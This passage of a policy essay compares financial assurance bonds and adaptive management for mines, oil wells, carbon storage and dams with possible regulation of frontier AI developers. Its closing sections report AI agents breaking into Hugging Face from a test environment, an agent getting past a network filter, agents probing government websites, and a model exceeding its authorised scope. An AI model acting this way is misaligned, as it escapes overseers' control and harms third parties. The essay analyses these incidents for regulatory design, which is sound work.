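Kysar wants to set the bond at the worst case that meets some threshold of plausibility. He points to a federal rule on environmental impact statements that required agencies to consider unlikely catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported them, but to leave out pure conjecture. A committee could follow such a rule, though two committees might apply it differently. He also reports that some economists think bonds can be smaller than the worst case, since firms already fear lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Bottle deposits support this view, because a deposit may not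 cover the cost of the worst litter but still brings most bottles back. However, customers fully control whether they return a bottle. A small bond may be enough to make a firm careful, but a careful firm can still have an accident, and the bond will then be too small to compensate the victims.

Sureties would do some of the regulating in Kysar's scheme, as insurers do under an insurance requirement. They would charge more for products whose effects nobody had studied, giving manufacturers a reason to study those effects. If no surety would guarantee a product at a price the industry could pay, Kysar would take that as powerful evidence that its dangers were large compared with its benefits. But sureties, like insurers, may refuse to guarantee even a product that is very probably harmless, because of the capital they would have to hold against the worst case.

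Kysar also discusses replacing the bond in stages. An industry that had operated safely for some years could move to a shared fund that its members paid for, and eventually the government would take over the remaining liability. This would release the bonded money sooner but transfer the cost of the harms that take longest to appear to taxpayers.

### A bond for a frontier developer

Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for assurance bonds from AI developers. The catastrophe bonds that Reti and Weil proposed in AI Frontiers would put investors' money at risk rather than the developer's. OpenAI's reported idea of setting aside investors' money for claims is closer to an assurance bond, but no outside authority would decide how much the company set aside or when it could take the money back.

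A developer as large as Anthropic could afford a bond that would put the example firm out of business. Anthropic could post $50 billion without a surety if its share sale raised as much as it reportedly hoped. Carrying the bond would cost $1.5 billion a year, about 3 per cent of the company's average yearly spending commitments on computing.

The worst case is hard to name. If the authority took it to be an engineered pandemic that did as much damage as COVID-19 did in the United States, the bond would be $16 trillion and its carrying cost $480 billion a year. No developer could post it, so the bond would amount to a ban. The choice between $50 billion and $16 trillion depends on which disasters the authority finds plausible, and AI researchers disagree about that. The developer knows its own system best but gains from a low figure. A developer that had warned investors of catastrophic or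 existential risks, as Anthropic reportedly did, would struggle to dismiss the higher figure as pure conjecture.

A legislature could avoid the argument by fixing the bond at an amount that large developers can afford, such as $20 billion. Victims of smaller accidents could then be sure of payment, and developers would lose money when they caused one. But a fixed bond would not fall when a developer produced reassuring evidence, so the incentive to do research would disappear. It would also give developers no added reason to limit harm beyond $20 billion.

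The developer would need to give the authority the money before testing the system, and perhaps before training it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, so a bond due only at release could have come too late.

Deciding when to return the developer's bond is harder. A mining company can finish restoring a hillside, and a satellite operator can bring its satellite down. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can also finish, by switching the model off and deleting the weights. The authority might then wait a few years for delayed harm, such as a flaw in software the model had written, before returning the money. But once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can't show that nobody will misuse one. A strict authority would keep that bond forever. A more practical one might return it once newer models had made the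 old one obsolete, reasoning that a criminal would no longer bother to use it. This would reward developers for making older models obsolete, even if the newer models were unsafe.

Developers also release models often. If each model needed its own $50 billion bond for several years, a developer would soon need to keep more money in escrow than it could raise. One bond for the whole company would be simpler, and the authority could revise the amount after each major training run. The company would then get its money back only if it stopped developing frontier models, so the bond would work like a permanent reserve.

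Evidence would reduce the bond only if it showed that the system could not cause some disaster or that the disaster's effects would be limited. If independent biologists tried hard to get a model to help them make a dangerous virus and learned only what they could find in a textbook, the authority might drop the pandemic from its list. A filter that blocked 99 per cent of dangerous requests would be weaker evidence, because a virus made with help from the remaining 1 per cent would do just as much damage. Limits on what an agent can do, such as a cap on the payments it can make, might reduce the worst case directly.

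Such tests can show that a model has an ability more easily than that it lacks one, because a different prompt or a better tool may bring out something the testers missed. Perrings's warning about research that firms pay for also applies, since the developer would want to choose the testers and the tests. His rule does allow a smaller bond if a new model closely resembles one that people have used safely for a year. The authority could then treat most of the new model as familiar and charge only the expected harm for that part. But the largest worst cases come from models that can do things their predecessors could not, and the authority would again have to conjecture the worst case for those models.

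## What bonding rules achieved for mines and oil wells

Governments already require bonds for many ordinary hazards, including mines, landfills and oil wells. Most of these bonds cover a foreseeable duty rather than a conjectured worst case. When an oil well stops producing, its operator has to plug it, remove the equipment and restore the land. Otherwise the well may leak methane or pollute groundwater. Contractors have plugged many thousands of wells, so regulators know roughly what the work costs.

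*Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (Boyd, 2001), a review of American rules, separates duties that are certain to arise from liabilities that may never arise. The owner of a landfill will have to cap it one day, and usually posts a bond for that. The owner usually buys insurance against the risk that the landfill will contaminate the neighbours' groundwater. When the duty is certain to arise, the bond should equal the cost of the clean-up, because a smaller bond leaves part of the bill to the public and a larger one ties up capital for no benefit.

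A surety charges little to guarantee a known duty because it expects the firm to do the work and pays only if the firm does not. At the 1994 rates Boyd quotes, a $1 million bond would cost a firm $12,000 a year. The price depends mainly on how likely the firm is to go bankrupt, whereas an insurer's premium can vary several-fold with a customer's safety record. A surety therefore has more influence than an insurer over which firms can operate, but less over how carefully they work.

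### Who loses when a firm fails

The safest form of security is cash, or a certificate of deposit, in an account that the regulator can draw on. A firm can instead buy a surety bond, usually from an insurance company, or a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the regulator. In both cases the guarantor can reclaim the money from the firm, if the firm can still pay. Some firms pay into a trust fund over several years, so the fund may be only partly filled when the regulator needs it. The weakest form is self-bonding, in which a firm passes a test of its finances and posts no security.

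Suppose an operator goes bankrupt with ten unplugged wells that will each cost $71,000 to clean up, or $710,000 in total. Its creditors, including the state, recover 10 cents on the dollar, and guarantors hold no collateral.

| Security | State recovers | Guarantor loses | Public pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $710,000 in cash | $710,000 | No guarantor | Nothing |
| Surety bond or letter of credit for $710,000 | $710,000 | $639,000 | Nothing |
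| Surety bond for $25,000 | $93,500 | $22,500 | $616,500 |
| Self-bond for $710,000 | $71,000 | No guarantor | $639,000 |

The $25,000 bond protects the public barely more than the self-bond does. Many oil operators have posted bonds of about this size because regulators accept "blanket" bonds, which cover all of a firm's wells for one small sum.

Guarantors ask for collateral to protect themselves, which makes a surety bond more like a cash deposit for the firm that buys it. They do not always get the collateral, however. A Texas federal judge ruled in March 2026 that two insurers could not claim about $105 million of it from the oil producer W&T Offshore, as Martínez (2026) reported in *Oil Co. Needn't Give $105M To Bond Insurers, Judge Rules*. A surety that fears such an outcome has reason to turn weak firms away at the start.

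### The Texas experiment

Texas provides the best evidence of what bonds change. A 1991 rule required only some oil and gas producers to post them. In 2001 the state extended the requirement to every producer, effective March 2002. A $25,000 bond could cover up to ten wells, and a $250,000 bond could cover a hundred or more. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to measure the effects.

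The design depends on the timing of licence renewals. Producers renew their licences once a year, and each had to post a bond at its first renewal after the rule took effect. A firm that renewed in February 2002 could therefore operate for another year without a bond, while one that renewed in March could not. The state assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose one that delayed the bond, and Boomhower's online appendix shows that firms with different months had similar output. Any sudden difference between them was probably due to the bond.

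The requirement raised the share of firms leaving the industry by 4.5 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the method, from a base of about 10 to 12 per cent. The table shows the estimated percentage of established producers that left in each year, with years running from March to February.

| Producers by size | Year before bonds | First year of bonds | Following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
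| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| All | 9.2 | 14.9 | 5.5 |

The smallest fifth of producers each earned less than about $27,000 a year. A surety would be unlikely to issue a bond for such a firm without collateral, and the firm could hardly post the cash itself. Some of these firms would probably have closed soon anyway, since fewer left in the following year than before the rule.

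The small firms that stayed produced less. Among the smallest 80 per cent, output fell by about 5 per cent when a firm became bonded, compared with firms still waiting to renew. In neighbouring years, renewing a licence had no measurable effect. But most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, and firms transferred unusually many leases to other operators in the weeks around their renewal. The production that disappeared altogether was oil and gas that was expensive to produce and may have cost society more than it was worth.

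Before the rule, firms leaving the industry left behind about 16 orphan wells a month, which are wells with no solvent owner to plug them. Afterwards, they left about 3 a month. Small departing firms left about two thirds fewer orphan wells per lease, down from 0.09 to 0.03, while the change for large firms was too small to distinguish from chance. The rate at which firms broke the state's rules fell by about 23 per cent. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that violations of water protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers but not among large ones, and that the small drillers with the worst records left the market.

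The evidence on abandoned wells is weaker than that on exits. A firm that quit at its first renewal never posted a bond, so Boomhower had to compare firms that left before March 2003 with firms that left later. Oil prices also rose over the following years, which made old wells worth keeping. But the result hardly changes when Boomhower allows for a trend over time, and the improvement was concentrated among the firms where the judgment-proof model predicts it.

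The bonds had these effects even though a $25,000 bond would not have paid to plug ten wells. They probably worked less by paying for clean-ups than by making each producer find a guarantor or put up its own money, which a self-bond would not have done.

Despite the rule, Texas still had nearly 8,900 orphan wells among more than 150,000 inactive ones in 2025, and at least eight had burst with brine since the previous October (The Texas Tribune, 2025). One reason may be that a solvent firm can sell an old well before it has to plug it. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to pass to firms with low revenues. The wells then produced about as much as similar wells that had not changed hands, but their owners were less likely to plug them. The data came from California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania, according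 to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). A bond that increased when a well passed to a financially weaker owner would make such sales less attractive. Utah has moved in this direction by demanding more from operators with many low-producing or at-risk wells (Environmental Defense Fund, *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells*, 2026).

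### Federal bonds frozen since the 1950s

The Bureau of Land Management sets the bonds for wells on federal land. In 1951 it set a minimum of $25,000 for all of an operator's wells in one state, and in 1960 it set a minimum of $10,000 for a single lease. It left both unchanged until 2024. If the $10,000 minimum had risen with inflation, it would have been about $109,000 by 2025. Wells also became deeper, which makes them more expensive to plug.

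The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Bureau of Land Management Should Address Risks from Insufficient Bonds* (2019) that the average bond was worth $2,122 per well in 2018, slightly less than the $2,207 of ten years earlier. Cleaning up a well typically cost between $20,000 and $145,000. About 84 per cent of the bonds, covering 99.5 per cent of the wells, were too small to pay even $20,000 per well, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Oil and Gas Bonding Fact Sheet* (2021). Between July 2017 and April 2019, the Bureau of Land Management identified 89 more wells that it would have to clean up because the bonds were too small.

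A rule that took effect in June 2024 raised the minimum lease bond fifteenfold and the minimum statewide bond twentyfold. The clean-up costs in the next table come from Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026). The group campaigns for higher bonds, but it used the government's average clean-up cost of $71,000 per well and official counts of the wells under each bond.

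| What the bond covers | Old minimum | Minimum since 2024 | Clean-up cost, median bond | Clean-up cost, average bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lease | $10,000 | $150,000 | $71,000 | $994,000 |
| An operator's wells in one state | $25,000 | $500,000 | $497,000 | $4.7 million |

The new minimums are enough to meet the clean-up cost for a typical bond but only 11 to 15 per cent of the average cost, because some bonds cover very many wells. An operator with 100 wells in a state still has the same minimum as one with ten.

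Even this increase may not last. In June 2026, the Bureau of Land Management proposed in *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) to restore the old minimums, arguing that high bonds tie up capital and reduce drilling. The Bureau took comments until 24 August and does not seem to have published a final rule by early October. It had also issued a separate rule, *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds*, which gives operators until June 2027 to increase their existing statewide bonds.

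The Bureau argues that low minimums are safe because it reviews bonds periodically and can demand more from risky operators. It had that power before 2024 too, yet 82 per cent of bonds stayed at the minimum. The Bureau replies that its reviews are now stricter and that, for example, an operator with more than half its wells idle must post a bond for the full cost. Targeting the worst cases seems sensible, but a firm whose wells are mostly idle may no longer be able to buy such a bond.

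In September 2026, New Mexico's State Land Office raised the minimum bond for oil and gas lessees on state land to $150,000, the first increase in 40 years. Previously, a company could post between $10,000 and $25,000 for what might be hundreds of wells, according to KANW's *New Mexico State Land Office finalizes increased bonding requirements* (2026). Industry groups dispute the office's authority, so the office asked a court to confirm it. Plugging a well in New Mexico now costs about $250,000 on average, according to KRWG's *Despite new rules, New Mexico's orphaned oil and gas wells multiply* (2026), so the new minimum would not cover even one average well.

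### The coal companies that guaranteed themselves

A 1977 federal law requires coal companies to post bonds for restoring the land they mine, but lets states accept self-bonds from companies that look financially strong. Three of the largest coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt between August 2015 and April 2016 as demand for coal fell. Together they had more than $2 billion in self-bonds.

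Wyoming held $411 million of Alpha's self-bonds and about $486 million of Arch's. When the companies went bankrupt, the state accepted priority claims of $61 million and $75 million, roughly 15 per cent of the bonded amount in each case. Taxpayers were lucky that the companies or their successors kept mining and later replaced the self-bonds with guarantees from sureties. If the mines had closed permanently, the state would have had to pay most of the cleanup cost.

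A state calls on a self-bond only when the firm has failed, and by then the bond has lost its value. A slump can also make several self-bonds worthless in the same year, which a state may not expect if it holds them from different coal companies. Boyd had warned in 2001 that financial tests give regulators less assurance than sureties and require more monitoring. He quoted the Coast Guard, which ran a similar scheme for oil tankers and had concluded that a company's assets could disappear without the agency knowing.

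### Why the bonds are too small

Firms have a reason to lobby for small bonds. Boyd points out that most of what a firm loses from a larger bond is clean-up costs it would otherwise have left to others. Somebody bears those costs with or without the bond, so the only new costs to society are paperwork, administration and tied-up capital. Industries rarely describe the costs this way. When Congress made shipowners prove they could pay for oil spills, opponents predicted that insurance would cost seven to nine times as much and that maritime trade might stop. The highest cost estimate was $450 million a year, but shipowners paid about $70 million in 1996, two years after the scheme began.

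The Bureau of Land Management's fear that higher bonds would discourage drilling also seems exaggerated, at least for financially sound firms, because guarantees are inexpensive. At the 1994 rates, a full $710,000 bond for ten wells would cost about $9,100 a year, or $910 per well. An operator who cannot afford that is unlikely to have the $71,000 needed to clean up each well when it runs dry.

Small firms have a better case, because sureties offer those rates to customers they trust. When sureties tightened their terms in the 1980s, many small and medium-sized coal operators struggled to find the required collateral. Legislators dislike rules that close small businesses, and American agencies must consider how new rules would affect such businesses. In 1998 a federal court overturned new bonding rules for metal mines because the agency had not properly followed the procedure for doing this.

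Boyd concludes that bonds have not eliminated small businesses from any industry. He cites a survey in which officials could not name a financially viable waste facility that had failed to get a guarantee. But the officials may have considered a facility unviable because it could not get one. In Texas, more than a quarter of the smallest producers left within a year, so legislators were right to expect closures. It is less clear that they should have worried about them, since these were often the firms that would have left their wells for the state to plug.

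Regulators have another reason to accept low bonds. If an agency demands $710,000 from a financially weak operator that has posted $25,000, the operator may close, and the agency must then plug its ten wells out of this year's budget. If the agency waits, the operator may plug some of the wells itself, or may not fail until after the current officials have left. Wyoming faced the same choice with mines that employed thousands of people. If it had demanded full replacement bonds immediately, the mines might have closed and left the state responsible for restoring them.

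### What depends on knowing the duty

Self-bonds would work even worse for a harm of unknown size. A coal company can go bankrupt for reasons unrelated to its mines, but the hypothetical firm's $50 billion accident would itself cause the bankruptcy, so the firm's promise to pay would be worth little. A bond fixed in dollars would also go out of date sooner, because estimates of the harm can change faster than the price of cement.

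Bonding rules would probably screen AI firms partly as they screened firms in Texas. Requiring firms to find an outside guarantor can keep out the weakest ones even when the bond is far smaller than the harm. However, a surety judges whether a firm will survive to do a job that the firm knows how to do. It has no comparable way to judge whether a new technology will cause a disaster, so a rich firm with a dangerous product could easily pass its test.

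The examples of the $50 billion bond and the frontier developer showed that neither the low price of these bonds nor the simple test for returning them carries over to advanced AI. GAO could find that federal bonds were too small only because the clean-up duty was known. It could compare a bond value of $2,122 with a clean-up cost of at least $20,000, but nobody could make that comparison for a harm that had never occurred.

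### Carbon storage and duties that outlive the firm

Carbon storage combines known duties with an uncertain harm. A company injects carbon dioxide deep underground, where it must stay for centuries to be useful. A bond can cover the ordinary duties of plugging the injection wells and monitoring the site. But a leak decades later might contaminate drinking water or return the gas to the air. The size of that liability is unknown, and the company may no longer exist. Boyd noted that the American rules of 2001 for other kinds of injection wells required assurance for plugging the wells but not for harm to third parties.

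Monitoring for a very long time need not require a very large fund. If monitoring costs $1 million a year and the fund earns 3 per cent after inflation, about $26 million would pay for 50 years and $33 million would pay for ever. At 1 per cent, 50 years would require $39 million, and monitoring for ever would require $100 million.

The uncertain leak is harder to provide for. To pay for a $1 billion repair 200 years from now, a company would have to set aside $2.7 million today at 3 per cent interest, or $137 million at 1 per cent. Even if everyone agrees on the cost and timing of the leak, the size of the deposit depends mostly on a guess about future interest rates. Ordinary insurance does not solve this because, as Boyd explains, many policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so a firm that closes leaves later victims without cover. Some policies do cover later claims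 for earlier events, but insurers try to avoid selling them.

Governments have responded by limiting how long the operator remains responsible. American rules for carbon storage normally require 50 years of monitoring after injection stops. European Union law lets an operator transfer a closed site to the state, normally after at least 20 years, if the evidence suggests that the gas will stay in place. The operator must first pay a contribution that covers at least the expected cost of 30 years of monitoring. The company can then recover its security, and the state remains responsible for the site after the company has gone. But if the site leaks after the transfer and the operator was not at fault, the public pays whatever the contribution does not cover.

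## Adaptive management: rules that change as evidence arrives

The European rule for carbon storage postpones a decision until monitoring has produced evidence. Adaptive management extends this idea to the whole life of an activity, as the regulator keeps revising the rules when new evidence comes in.

Adaptive management comes from ecologists who advised governments on fisheries, forests and dams in the 1970s. *Adaptive Management, a Personal History* (Holling and Sundstrom, 2015) traces the term to Holling's *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978). Governments often assessed a project once, before it began, and then found it hard to change course. IIASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a summary of Holling's book, gives the example of the Santee River, which engineers diverted into Charleston Harbor. The diversion trapped silt and made dredging more expensive, but it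 also generated electricity, so returning the river to its old course became politically impractical.

### The cycle, and how it differs from trial and error

Adapted from Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, the cycle runs as follows:

1. The regulator and the people affected agree on goals.
2. Scientists write down rival models of how the system works and what each model predicts for each possible action.
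3. The regulator chooses an action, partly for what its result will teach.
4. Somebody monitors the result at regular intervals.
5. The regulator adjusts the rules in response to the results.

A regulator can also announce beforehand what evidence will trigger a change, so that outsiders can check whether she acts on it.

A manager who works by trial and error skips the second step. She tries something and keeps doing it if the result seems good, but she cannot easily tell whether her action or the weather caused that result. If she had two models that predicted different results, the same result would be evidence for one and against the other. Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, adds that managers use trial and error to find the answer to a particular problem, while in adaptive management they monitor systematically to detect surprises.

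Walters and Holling (1990), in *Large Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, distinguish passive from active adaptive management. A passive manager acts on the single model that best fits the data and updates it as more data arrive. An active manager considers several models and sometimes chooses an action because its results will help distinguish between them, even if another action looks slightly better in the short run.

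Walters (1986), in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, argued for the active form with the example of sockeye salmon in the Fraser River in Canada. Over the range that managers had tried, more spawning fish meant more adults four years later. Nobody knew what would happen if many more fish spawned. The number of adults might level off, or it might fall as the young competed or caught diseases. An exercise in the book gives a formula for each possibility. With S million spawners, the typical number of returning adults in millions is

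S ÷ (0.1237 + 0.1025 × S) if the number levels off, and

S × e^(1.96 − 0.44 × S) if it falls.

Random variation of about 30 per cent a year hides the difference. The last column below shows how many years of data are needed for the gap between the curves to reach twice the standard error.

| Spawners (millions) | Adults if numbers level off (millions) | Adults if numbers fall (millions) | Years of data needed |
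|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 4.6 | about 320 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 5.9 | about 340 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 5.7 | about 9 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 4.9 | about 2 |

A passive manager who stays near 1 or 2 million spawners will never learn which curve is right, but a bold experiment would show this within a decade. Some biologists opposed such an experiment. They expected fishermen to protest, since every extra spawner is a fish that nobody catches, and preferred more laboratory and field research. Walters replied that some effects, such as disease among crowded fish, appear only when the whole river is crowded.

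### What information is worth

The value of information is the average result a decision-maker would get with the information, minus the average result without it. If both salmon curves are equally likely, the best compromise is to let about 1.8 million fish spawn, which leaves a typical catch of 4.01 million a year. A manager who knew the right curve would average 4.06 million. Knowing the curve is therefore worth about 50,000 fish a year, while letting 3 million spawn to identify it would reduce the catch by an average of about 690,000 fish a year for as long as the experiment lasted. On these formulas, the experiment is hardly worth making, because the best harvests under the two curves are similar. It would be worth more if they were very different.

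The hypothetical firm from earlier sections has more at stake. Suppose a regulator can require the firm to take its $30 million precaution, and thinks the annual odds of the firm's $50 billion accident are equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100.

| | Odds are 1 in 10,000 | Odds are 1 in 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the precaution | −$27.5 million | +$220 million | +$96.25 million |
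| Do not order it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn the odds, then decide | 0 | +$220 million | +$110 million |

Perfect knowledge is worth $13.75 million a year, the difference between $110 million and $96.25 million, so the regulator should not spend more than that to obtain it.

The regulator cannot get perfect knowledge, and for decades she will learn very little from the absence of an accident, so she needs a warning sign such as small leaks. Suppose these occur in 60 per cent of years at a dangerous plant and in 10 per cent of years at a safe one. The precaution is worth its price as long as the chance that this plant is dangerous exceeds 1 in 9, or about 11 per cent. One year without a leak lowers that chance from 50 to 31 per cent, a second to 16 and a third to 8. The regulator could therefore announce at the start that she will drop the requirement after three years without a leak. Monitoring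 for only one year would be worthless, because no result could change her decision. The three-year rule is worth about $3 million a year on average once the three years are over.

Adaptive management works only if the harm shows early signs, such as leaks, and whatever happens while the regulator is learning can be reversed. The regulator must also have the power to tighten the rules as well as relax them. Someone has to pay for monitoring every year, including years in which nothing happens.

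### How often anyone has done it

Westgate and colleagues searched the scientific literature up to October 2011 and found 1,336 articles on ecology, fisheries, forestry and conservation that discussed adaptive management. Only 61 claimed to carry it out. These described 54 projects, of which 27 reported quantitative results and 13 compared their results with an underlying model. Four of the 13 had lasted longer than ten years.

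The count may be too low, because agencies do not publish everything they do and another 58 articles described projects that were just starting. But the published projects are probably better than average. *Adaptive management* (Rist, Campbell and Frost, 2013) found that more than half of the studies that had implemented the method claimed success, but none measured its benefits or costs against an alternative.

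American duck hunting was the longest-running case, at 25 years, and Westgate and colleagues count the work on it among the strongest. *Adaptive Management and the Regulation of Waterfowl Harvests* had proposed adding the method to the existing process for setting hunting rules. Duck hunting meets the conditions unusually well because officials can count the ducks every year and follow a season that was too generous with a stricter one.

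### The Glen Canyon Dam

The best-known large-scale attempt at adaptive management is on the Colorado River below Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona. From 1963, the dam held back the floods and sand that had built the river's sandbars, and it released cold, clear water into a river that had been muddy and seasonally warm. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dam, has used an adaptive management programme and an advisory committee since 1997.

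The programme has released artificial floods to rebuild the sandbars, held the river's flow steady to help young native fish, varied it sharply to kill the eggs of introduced trout, and removed trout directly. Melis, Walters and Korman (2015), in *Surprise and Opportunity for Learning in Grand Canyon*, concluded that none of these experiments had yet shown clearly how to run the dam. An earlier check had found that only about half of the predictions in the 1995 environmental assessment were correct.

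There is only one river, so scientists have nothing to compare it with. The humpback chub, a threatened native fish, did badly in the 1990s when the water was cold, whether trout were few or many. It did better from 2003 to 2009, when the water was warmer and trout were few. The water warmed because the reservoir was shrinking, not as part of an experiment. Nobody had observed the chub in warm water with many trout. Melis and colleagues still consider the programme a scientific success, because the surprises revealed options that nobody had thought of. Critics they cite complain that it lacks measurable targets and has not led to lasting changes in how the dam operates.

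The floods have produced the clearest result. Under a protocol adopted in 2012, the agency can release one whenever tributaries have delivered enough sand. Three years later, Eos' *Building Sandbars in the Grand Canyon* reported that many sandbars had grown after each flood and that frequent floods might reverse the sandbars' decline. However, after the April 2023 flood, the agency released no more through the end of 2025. There was enough sand in autumn 2025 but no flood, which the Bureau of Reclamation (2025) attributed to operating constraints and a government shutdown. Walton (2025), in *Federal Water Tap, November 17, 2025*, quotes a letter in which an official blamed the lapse in federal funding.

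A newer experiment targeted smallmouth bass, which eat native fish. The bass pass through the dam from the reservoir and breed if the river below is warm enough. Officials consider releasing cold water from deep in the reservoir when the river reaches an explicit trigger, an average above 15.5°C for three days in a row. That water bypasses the turbines, so utilities have to buy replacement electricity. The Bureau of Reclamation (2026) put this cost at $19 million in 2024 and $6.5 million in 2025, and reported evidence that fewer young bass had survived.

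The estimated cost for 2026 was $25 million, according to The Washington Times (2026). In May the power distributors asked the Interior Secretary to reject the releases, the Arizona Daily Star reported. By August the river had reached about 20.5°C and had regularly exceeded the threshold for more than a month. The agency still declined to release cold water because of "significant hydropower generation concerns", according to an email obtained by the Associated Press (2026). It planned instead to rely on removing bass and altering the backwaters where they breed.

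The decision may have been defensible, since the river basin had just had its worst snowpack on record and the reservoir was only 23 per cent full. But the officials had two years of encouraging evidence, an undisputed measurement and a trigger set in advance. The trigger only required them to consider a release, not to make one, and the people who would have lost out from a release were better organised than those who wanted to protect the fish.

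### Planned adaptation and money

Health and safety regulators use a related method called planned adaptation, in which an agency commits in advance to review a rule and arranges for new evidence to be available when it does. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) starts from the principle that old rules should match what experts know today, and surveys American programmes to see which ones arrange for this. American air quality law, for example, requires a review of the national standards every five years with the help of an independent scientific committee. The responsible agency has often missed the deadline, but citizens can sue to enforce it because it is set by law.

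*Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes adaptive licensing, which approves medicines in stages. A regulator approves a drug earlier, but conditionally and only for the patients with the most to gain. Those patients are then tracked through registries and health records, and the regulator widens, narrows or withdraws the licence in response. If the drug has an unexpected side effect and the regulator acts quickly, only a limited group is exposed to it.

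Neither method makes anyone lose money by ignoring evidence, but an adjustable charge could. Suppose a large company ran the example plant and paid a yearly fee equal to the expected harm. If both estimates were equally likely, the fee would start at about $252 million. It would fall to about $45 million after three years without a leak, or rise to about $429 million after a leak in the first year. The company would then want the monitoring to continue and would have reason to prevent leaks. A refundable bond can reward reassuring evidence in a similar way. But the company would also have a reason to hide leaks, so somebody else would have to do the monitoring. The company might also fix the small leaks cheaply without making the large accident less likely, and leaks would then stop being a useful sign of that risk.

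### Safety frameworks for frontier AI

Frontier AI developers publish safety frameworks that resemble adaptive rules. A framework names dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and describes the safeguards a model needs once tests show that it has those abilities. These tests serve as the monitoring, and reaching a capability threshold triggers the requirement for safeguards.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires such frameworks from developers that train models with more than a set amount of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final bill, a developer must describe its thresholds, its safeguards and any criteria for updating the framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any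 material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.

The review date is therefore binding, but the developer chooses the thresholds and decides whether its model has crossed them. It can weaken a threshold if it explains why. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company covered. A developer must report loss of control over a model only once it has caused death or injury, although it must also report some cases in which a model deceives the developer to evade monitoring. Yearly reviews are also slow. If the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four months, as Trout and colleagues reported, it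 grows eightfold between reviews.

The law still gives outsiders something to check, because it prohibits false statements about compliance and requires weakened rules to be published. But the Glen Canyon programme was more open than the law requires, and that openness did not produce the release in 2026.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which took effect in February 2026, removed an earlier promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reason was competition, since a developer that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals. This is a serious argument, because a pause by only one company may not reduce the danger to the public much. But the evidence behind the change concerned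 the competitive disadvantage of pausing, not the danger of the models. The new version keeps the monitoring, through published safety roadmaps and risk reports, but loosens the rules on how the company must respond.

Developers nevertheless paused some work several times later that year. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Press Trust of India traced this to an agent that had got past a network filter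 on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed government websites over the summer. Reuters then cited a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

| Decision | Was the trigger set in advance? | Who decided? | What happened when it became costly? |
|---|---|---|---|
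| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Yes | Anthropic | The company removed the pledge |
| OpenAI's "Critical" cyber level for GPT-6 Astra | Yes | OpenAI | Release began two days after the announcement, with the strongest cyber abilities restricted |
| OpenAI's August pause | No published threshold is known | OpenAI | Training resumed within weeks |
| Anthropic's August pause | No published threshold is known | Anthropic | The pause lasted several weeks |
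| OpenAI's September pause | No published threshold is known | OpenAI | The company said it would resume when confident in added safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No published threshold is known | OpenAI | The company gave up the planned October release |

These pauses are evidence that companies can stop despite competition. OpenAI gave up a planned release of an important model, apparently without a legal order. But most of the pauses followed incidents, as in trial and error, and none had a published test for outsiders to judge whether training should resume. A company's confidence in its own safeguards is a weak trigger for resuming when every week of delay costs it money. The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra is closer to the adaptive ideal, because a threshold set beforehand led to a specific response and OpenAI could later widen or narrow access.

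### Where the method fails

A regulator can revise the rules for a model only while the developer controls it. The developer can add a filter to a model on its own servers or withdraw an ability, but it cannot do this to copies of published weights, and anyone who holds a copy can remove the safeguards. Monitoring may still reveal how people misuse the model, but the regulator can no longer apply new rules to those copies.

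Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw that would lead to $50 billion of harm, for an expected harm of $50 million. If a year of restricted use would expose four out of five such flaws before they did damage, waiting a year before publishing the weights would reduce the expected harm by $40 million. Finding the flaw a year after publication might not reduce it at all.

Testing in private is safer than publication but is not always reversible, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test environment. Active adaptive management is particularly difficult with AI because giving a system more freedom to find out whether it is safe could itself cause a disaster. Walters could recommend a bold experiment because the worst result was some years of poor fishing. If the first clear evidence that an AI system is dangerous is a catastrophe, there may be no chance to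 revise the rules.

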